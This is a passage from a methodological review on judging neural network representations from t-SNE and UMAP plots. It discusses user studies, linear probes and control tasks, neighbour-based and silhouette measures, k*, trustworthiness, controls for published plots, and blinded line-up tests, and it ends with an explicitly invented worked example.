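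The ratings are based on published benchmarks, user studies and case studies. Two of the researchers independently collected claims about each method from these sources, then agreed on a verdict. When sources conflicted, they gave more weight to user studies than to case studies. Settings such as perplexity can change how well a method suits a task, but hardly any of the papers reported their settings, so the researchers rated each method as a whole.

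The evidence is strongest for clusters. In a user study by Xia and colleagues, participants identified clusters and outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, but compared distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as PCA. Ventocilla and Riveiro, who compared people's performance on cluster analysis with computed clustering measures, reached a similar conclusion. But Jeon and colleagues report no user-study result for class separability. They rely on work showing that t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate the distance between classes, citing the 2024 study by Benato and colleagues among other sources. They also acknowledge that both methods show well how mixed the classes are.

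A PCA plot, the recommended alternative, can leave out most of the variance and fail to show as distinct two classes that a linear probe separates easily.

People's judgements of separation are another source of error. In *Uncovering How Scatterplot Features Skew Visual Class Separation*, Bae, Fujiwara and colleagues (2025) asked 150 people to compare pairs of scatterplots with blue and orange points and choose the plot in which the colours were more separated. The study used 294 plots, selected from almost 7,000 plots of real data to cover a wide range of shapes and densities. Everyone agreed on some pairs, but on one pair eight people chose one plot and seven chose the other.

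Bae and colleagues also calculated 70 features of each plot and combined 26 of them into a model, which predicted people's answers better than the best existing measure of visual separation. No single standard score therefore captures what viewers see, which limits how far the results for neighbourhood hit and label spreading apply to a reader who only looks at a plot. However, the study did not test whether participants' judgments of separation would have predicted a classifier's accuracy.

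### Mixing and distance

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Jeon and colleagues count both how much the classes mix and how far apart they lie as class separability, while the favourable studies measured mixing. A neighbourhood hit depends only on the colours of nearby points, so it stays the same if the gap between two pure groups doubles. The width of the gap doesn't affect label spreading either, provided it is wider than the steps between points within each group. Accuracy is similar, since an input on the right side of a boundary counts as correct at any distance from it.

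The mixing of classes in a t-SNE plot should often track accuracy, because both depend largely on which inputs are neighbours, and t-SNE tries to preserve neighbours. The width of the gaps may not track accuracy, since Bergam and colleagues proved that widely separated groups and barely separated ones can have the same t-SNE plot.

Published readings of plots often cite both the compactness of clusters and how little they overlap. *Classification of Different Fermentation Stages of Black Tea Using a Lightweight CNN* (2026) compares t-SNE plots of a network before and after an improvement, and concludes that the improved network has "better classification ability" because its clusters are more compact and overlap less. The reduced overlap is reasonable evidence for this, especially if the network wasn't trained on the plotted images. But the compactness is poor evidence, because t-SNE adjusts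 its scale to the local density and so tends to even out differences in spread.

A t-SNE or UMAP plot is more likely to reveal a large failure to separate classes than to show which of two good networks is better. If one network mixes its classes and another does not, their plots may well show the difference. When both networks separate their classes cleanly, the plots differ mainly in the width of the gaps and the tightness of the groups, which t-SNE and UMAP represent badly.

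*Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* (2026) includes t-SNE plots of 512 activations per person. Two groups of patients formed apparent clusters, while people with early signs of neurodegeneration partly overlapped with healthy people. Most of the network's errors came from the boundary between those last two groups, so the overlap matched the network's behaviour. The researchers still state that the plots are for illustration only, not quantitative evidence of class separability. They also report the perplexity, the number of iterations and the seed.

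Such restraint seems uncommon. Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who use projections in their research. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get an interpretable or attractive plot with well-separated classes or clusters, and four said they did so without understanding what the settings do. Three used UMAP because they feared reviewers might object to a less familiar method, and one had used it on an adviser's recommendation "without verification". Two of eight specialists in projection methods, interviewed separately, suggested that people are naturally biased towards well-separated clusters.

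Adjusting the settings in this way weakens even the link between mixing and accuracy. Suppose the settings and the seed cause all of the error for the reader whose estimates are typically off by five points. If a researcher makes 15 plots of a new network and publishes the tidiest next to a single plot of the old network, the new network's plot will look better almost nine times out of ten, even if the new network is two points less accurate.

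## Measuring the layer directly and testing the plot against controls

A researcher can use the activations themselves, before any projection, to measure how well a layer separates classes. Different measures reflect different meanings of "good", so the right one depends on what the plot was supposed to show.

### Linear probes and their baselines

Linear-probe accuracy is a relevant measure of how good a representation is if the network's output layer is linear, or if someone plans to train a simple classifier on the hidden layer for a new task.

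The probe has to be scored on inputs that were not in its training data. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes a language model's decisions about when to intervene, trained each probe on 70% of the examples and tested it on the other 30%. It also used only the training examples to choose which layer to report. If it had picked the layer with the best test score, part of that layer's lead over the others would have been luck.

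A random split is not enough when inputs come in groups. Microscope patches from one patient resemble one another, so a probe trained on some of them may recognise the patient in the rest. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which uses short scenarios about people's behaviour, left entire types of scenario out of training so that the probe could not rely on recurring settings.

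The score also needs a baseline. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, a probe that always predicts that class scores 90%. Researchers can also train the same classifier on word counts for text or raw pixels for images. The word-count baseline changed two of the three conclusions in the BERT study. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions in training, argues for a stricter baseline, which should be the strongest classifier anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

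A low score is weak evidence that the information is missing. As *Excess Separability* points out, it shows only that a linear classifier could not find the property in that layer. The property may be present in a non-linear form or in another layer.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A high score can come more from what the probe learns than from the layer. If the activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an early language model that represents each word by numbers that depend on its sentence. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict random tags, with each distinct word keeping the same tag wherever it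 appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can reproduce them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. The table shows it for three probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
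| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one, and it memorised random tags almost as well as it learned real ones. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so much of its accuracy on real tags could have come from memorising words. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because probes can identify the word itself more easily there.

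However, the model being probed can also contribute to low selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when that model had random weights. If the random-tag score depended only on the probe, it would have stayed the same.

A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as the way to interpret probe accuracy and describes the control only as random labels for inputs. But how the labels are randomised matters. If every input gets its own random label, any probe's accuracy on held-out inputs should be at chance, and a higher score points to duplicates or another leak. Hewitt and Liang's version gives each word a fixed random label, so it can measure memorisation on held-out data, where the same words recur. With images, the nearest equivalent would be a random label for each patient or camera.

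### Neighbours and distances in the full layer

k-nearest-neighbour accuracy is the relevant measure for image search, or for a classifier that compares new inputs with stored ones. It is also the closest match to a t-SNE or UMAP plot. Researchers can compute it on the layer and on the plot with the same inputs and the same k. If it is 95% in the layer and 80% in the plot, the projection has mixed classes that the layer keeps apart. If it is 80% in both, most of the mixing is probably in the layer.

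Nearest-neighbour accuracy depends on how distance is defined. An activation that ranges over thousands will outweigh hundreds that range between 0 and 1, and many irrelevant activations can hide a useful one. Near-duplicates inflate the accuracy, because two frames of the same video will usually be each other's nearest neighbours even if the layer barely groups different videos of the same thing. Taking the neighbours from one set of videos and the test inputs from another avoids this.

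The silhouette score measures "good" in a different sense, as tight groups with wide gaps between them, but a classifier may need neither. In the example where only one of 768 activations is useful, typical distances are about 39.2 within a class and 39.6 between classes. The silhouette score in the layer is therefore only about 0.01, even though a linear rule is right 99.9% of the time.

The silhouette score also penalises classes that form several groups. Suppose class A forms two equal, tiny clumps 10 units apart, and class B forms one clump halfway between them. A point in class A is on average 5 units from the rest of its own class and 5 from class B. Its score is therefore 0, which usually indicates overlap, even though all its nearest neighbours belong to class A.

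A silhouette score computed on the layer is most useful for checking whether the gaps in a plot exist there, because Bergam and colleagues proved that the plot's score cannot establish this. But a low score in the layer does not mean the plot is wrong about which inputs are neighbours. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* notes that data with a poor silhouette score can still produce a good layout, because t-SNE and UMAP adjust distances to suit each neighbourhood.

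### The k* distribution

An average over all classes can hide large differences between them. In *k\* Distribution*, Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) propose a measure that describes each class separately. For each input, they rank all the other inputs from nearest to farthest. The input's k\* is the rank of the first one from a different class, which they divide by the size of the input's own class. The result is high for an input deep inside a large, pure group and low for one next to another class.

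The shape of the distribution then gives each class one of three labels, according to its skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. If most values are low (skewness above 0.5), Kotyan and colleagues call the class fractured. If most are high (below −0.5), they call it clustered, and anything in between counts as overlapped. They tested the image classifier ResNet-50 on 16 classes with 80 images each. These are the results for four of the classes, measured on the network's output scores:

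| Class | Mean k* | Skewness | Label | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.57 | −0.84 | Clustered | 100% |
| Car | 0.45 | −0.17 | Overlapped | 93.75% |
| Bicycle | 0.15 | 2.60 | Fractured | 97.5% |
| Dog | 0.14 | 2.88 | Fractured | 95% |

t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same scores showed tight groups, while PCA and Isomap plots showed overlap, so the plots alone left it unclear which classes the network kept together.

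The measure describes how pure the neighbourhoods are, and Kotyan and colleagues warn that it does not indicate accuracy. For example, the network classified bicycles more accurately than cars, even though bicycles were fractured. Purity and accuracy were still related across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with average accuracy of 74.9% for the 935 fractured classes and 97.1% for the nine clustered ones.

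k* is sensitive to single points. If one mislabelled image lies beside an image that is otherwise surrounded by its own class of 80, its value falls to 1/80, the same as for an image in the middle of the wrong class. The name "fractured" can also mislead, since low values arise both when a class splits into pieces and when two classes mix evenly. In the 768-activation example, most inputs would meet the other class within their first ten or so neighbours out of 2,000, so both classes would count as fractured even though a straight boundary separates them almost perfectly.

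### Measuring what the projection preserved

Even if the layer scores well, the plot may be a poor picture of it. Two standard measures, trustworthiness and continuity, compare each point's neighbours in the plot with its neighbours in the layer. Trustworthiness falls when the plot places strangers together. With n inputs and k neighbours, it is

T(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i,j) − k)

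where the inner sum covers the inputs j that are among i's k nearest neighbours in the plot but not in the layer, and r(i,j) is the rank of j among i's neighbours in the layer. Continuity uses the same formula with plot and layer exchanged, so it falls when the plot tears neighbours apart.

Trustworthiness can be high even when a plot gets some neighbours badly wrong. Suppose a plot has 1,000 points and k is 10. If one of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the plot is only its 500th nearest in the layer, and the other nine are correct, trustworthiness is still 0.95. A random arrangement would score about 0.5. The choice of k also affects the result, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* notes that it is unclear whether k should match the perplexity or number of neighbours used for the plot.

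Trustworthiness and continuity use only the order of neighbours, so they cannot detect exaggerated gaps. For example, Bergam and colleagues' impostor datasets get the same scores as the originals, however weak the impostors' clusters are.

A distance-fit plot can reveal the difference. It shows every pair of inputs as a dot, with the pair's distance in the layer on one axis and in the projection on the other. For an impostor dataset, the layer distances would fall in a narrow band while the projection distances spread widely. *A Unified Toolkit for Evaluating Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Techniques* (Amirani, 2026) includes such plots among the diagnostics for t-SNE and UMAP. Amirani also warns against judging different methods by their final loss, since each method minimises a different quantity.

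### Finding out why an expected cluster is missing

Trustworthiness and continuity do not use class labels, so they cannot show why a class fails to appear as one group. To find the reason, *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* examines the weighted neighbour graph before the algorithm places any points. For UMAP, this is the graph of merged links. For t-SNE, it contains the strongest affinities, which together make up 90% of the total.

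For each input, precision is the share of its link weight that goes to inputs of its own class. It resembles a neighbourhood hit, except that it uses the links that will pull points together rather than the finished plot. Recall measures whether the class holds together:

R = |TP| / (|TP| + α|FN| + (1 − α)|FN′|)

TP contains the inputs of the same class that are linked directly to this one, and FN contains those that are not. FN′ is the part of FN that cannot be reached even through a chain of links within the class. The researcher chooses α between 0 and 1. A value of 0 requires only that chains connect the class, while 1 requires direct links between all its members.

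If an input has four links, two to its own class with weights 1.0 and 0.8 and two to other classes with weights 0.5 and 0.2, its precision is 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.72. If its class has ten other members, of which two are linked directly to the input, six are reachable only through chains and two are unreachable, its recall is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5 with α = 0 and 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2 with α = 1.

If precision is low, the graph already mixes the classes, and a layout that follows it will mix them too. If precision and recall are high but the class appears in pieces, the layout caused the split. The paper's example uses 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from a brain, divided into eight classes. In one UMAP plot, one class appeared in two pieces with another class between them, although recall with α = 0 was very high. Another run with the same settings showed the class in one piece.

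The paper also uses the two scores to search for a perplexity. At the default of 30, t-SNE split classes in the nerve-fibre data into several groups, and the search returned 606 instead. Choosing the perplexity this way is reasonable for someone who wants to see known classes. In a comparison of networks, however, it would use the labels to make the plots look cleaner, so the researchers would at least have to run the same search for each network.

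### Controls for a published plot

Direct measurements show how good the layer is. Controls show whether training the network is the reason for what appears in the plot.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Plot the raw inputs | The classes were already separate in the data |
| Plot the same network before training | The architecture and input format produce the groups |
| Plot held-out inputs, ideally from another source | The network memorised its training set or relies on a shortcut |
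| Shuffle the labels | Chance or memorisation produces the match between groups and classes |
| Repeat with several seeds and settings | The result depends on one lucky layout |
| Treat all compared networks identically | The procedure favours one network |

The raw-input and untrained baselines would have shown how little of the structure in the MNIST plots comes from training. The same problem affects probes. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) studied a network that designs molecules step by step. Linear probes could read eleven chemical properties from its activations, but an untrained network with the same architecture gave essentially the same scores, with a difference of no more than 0.005 for drug-likeness. The scores are therefore not evidence that training taught the network chemistry. The information came from the way the network receives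 and combines descriptions of atoms. Shuffling the labels could not have exposed this, because the layer does contain the information.

Shuffled labels can be used as a control in two ways. Randomly recolouring a finished plot gives the neighbourhood hit expected by chance, but almost any real structure scores higher than that, even the structure in raw pixels. For a plot of training inputs, a harder test is to retrain the network on shuffled labels. If the retrained network's plot has equally clean groups, the original plot is no evidence that the network learned anything useful for new inputs.

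Researchers can report the range of neighbourhood hits across seeds and settings and print the plot with the median value. They should choose this rule before looking at the results. Identical treatment means using the same inputs, number of points, PCA step (if there is one), and list of perplexities and seeds. Dots should also have the same size and opacity, since larger or more opaque dots can make a group look denser.

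### A blinded test of what viewers can see

Measurements and controls don't test whether people read the plot correctly. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed a test for this, modelled on a police line-up, in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*. Researchers hide the real plot among null plots, which are made from data without the structure in question. A viewer who has not seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different. With 19 null plots, a viewer who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot.

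The usual danger is that people see patterns in noise. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) cites a published plot in which scientists saw separate groups of genes, although the groups did not differ in gene activity. Buja and colleagues also suggest showing people only null plots at first, so that they learn how much structure can appear by chance.

The choice of null plots determines which claim is tested. Plots with shuffled colours test whether position and class are related at all. Plots from 19 untrained copies of the network, each with different random weights, test whether training made a visible difference, which is closer to what researchers usually want to claim.

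Testing whether viewers can rank networks requires a variation on this design, because all the plots come from real networks. Researchers could improve on Draganov and Dohn's comparison as follows:

1. Train many networks from different random starting weights, with gaps in accuracy that match those in published comparisons.
2. Plot the same held-out inputs for every network with the same settings, and arrange the plots in sets of four.
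3. Shuffle the order within each set and hide the accuracies.
4. Fix one question in advance, such as "Which network has the lowest test accuracy?", and state the chance rate of 25%.
5. Compare the answers with network accuracy and, separately, with the accuracy of a linear probe on the plotted layer.

The last step would distinguish viewers' errors from the effects of later layers.

Suppose the researchers want at least an 80% chance of detecting a true success rate of 50%, using the usual significance threshold of 0.05. By the binomial distribution, they need at least 26 sets, and viewers must get at least 11 of the 26 right. Viewers who were only guessing would reach 11 with a probability of about 0.04, and viewers with a 50% success rate would reach it with a probability of about 0.84.

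This calculation assumes 26 different sets with one independent answer each, so it does not apply to 26 people looking at the same set. In one line-up in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014), 12 of 72 viewers picked the real plot out of 20, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.0077. If all 72 had guessed independently, the probability of 12 or more correct answers would have been about 0.0002. The reported value is probably higher because it allows for everyone having seen the same 19 null plots, one of which might have stood out by chance.

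Beating chance is also weak evidence that such plots are useful. The success rate would be better evidence, and with 100 sets the researchers could estimate a rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. They could add a few very easy sets to identify viewers who are not trying. Li and colleagues did this with 454 participants and excluded 11.

Such a test can assess a plot as evidence, but it is a poor way to choose between two networks when a probe is available. In Li and colleagues' experiment, viewers looked for curved patterns in the errors of statistical models. They detected the patterns in 32% of the line-ups, while a conventional test detected them in 69%. Li and colleagues consider the lower sensitivity an advantage in that setting, because many of the patterns viewers missed were too slight to matter. But a difference of two percentage points between two networks may matter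 a great deal.

### An invented example

Suppose a team trains two networks, A and B, to recognise five equally common leaf diseases. The example and all its figures are invented. The team uses t-SNE, with a perplexity of 30 and five seeds, to plot each network's last hidden layer for 2,000 test images from farms that supplied no training images. It then trains linear probes on 4,000 other images that neither network was trained on, and tests the probes on the plotted images.

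| Measure | Network A | Network B | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood hit in the plot, range over seeds | 86–89% | 85–89% | 41–44% |
| 15-nearest-neighbour accuracy in the layer | 91% | 90% | 48% |
| Linear probe | 96% | 91% | 62% |
| Linear probe, shuffled labels | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The two plots look alike, with five groups that blur at the edges. Both are much cleaner than the untrained network's plot, so training improved the layer. But the probe makes more than twice as many errors on network B as on network A. With 2,000 test images, the standard error of the five-point difference is about 0.8 points, and two further training runs of each network give similar scores. Network A may separate some difficult cases along a direction that contributes little to the distances between inputs, which would explain why its neighbours are hardly purer than network B's.

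A careful author might write: "The t-SNE plots show similar class structure in both networks. A linear probe classified 96% of held-out images correctly from network A's last hidden layer, 91% from network B's, and 62% from an untrained network's. The class is therefore easier to read linearly from network A's layer. We use the plots only to show which diseases tend to mix."

The author should not conclude from the matching plots that the two representations are equally good. The author also should not run more seeds until network A's plot looks better, even though the probe suggests that network A is better.

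### Confirming and exploring

Whether a plot needs all these checks depends on its purpose. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. In some, scientists explored their data with a projection, then tested what they found by other means. In one study of fly brains, researchers used a PCA plot to identify molecules that a drug might have affected, then measured those molecules individually.

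More often, scientists had a new way of measuring something, coloured the points in a plot by a known category, and treated visible separation as proof that the measurements could distinguish the categories. One team used an electronic "tongue" to tell which flowers honey came from, and relied on the groups in a PCA plot. The reasoning is the same for hidden layers, with the network in place of the measuring device. Cashman and colleagues recommend training a classifier to test whether the categories can be distinguished, because it can use all the information in the data while a projection discards some.

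A third group of papers combined the two. They checked that known classes separated, took this as a sign that the layout was meaningful, and then recoloured the same plot to look for something new. The check gives limited support to what the recolouring shows, because a new subgroup would appear within a class, where the layout can be wrong even if it separates the classes correctly.

Cashman and colleagues acknowledge that their small sample does not represent the tens of thousands of papers their search found. They also left out computer science, where most hidden-layer plots appear, so their findings do not show how common each practice is in that field.

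These plots are still useful for exploration, because a false lead does little harm if someone checks it. A dot of the wrong colour inside a group may be a mislabelled image, an ambiguous one, a classification error or an artefact of the projection. Opening the image and listing its nearest neighbours in the full layer will often show which. A k* of 1 in the layer can flag such inputs even when they don't stand out in the plot.

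If one class forms two clumps, the researcher can check whether the split persists across seeds and whether the neighbour graph links the two parts. Looking at examples from each clump may then suggest a reason for the split, as it did for the light and dark house numbers.

The researcher should test that explanation on new inputs. Cashman and colleagues found several papers that ran statistical tests on the projected points, which is known as double dipping. If someone draws a boundary between two clumps because they look different, a test on the same coordinates will almost always find a difference, even if the clumps arose by chance. It would be sounder to label new images by the suspected property, such as lighting or camera type, and measure whether a probe can predict that property from the layer.
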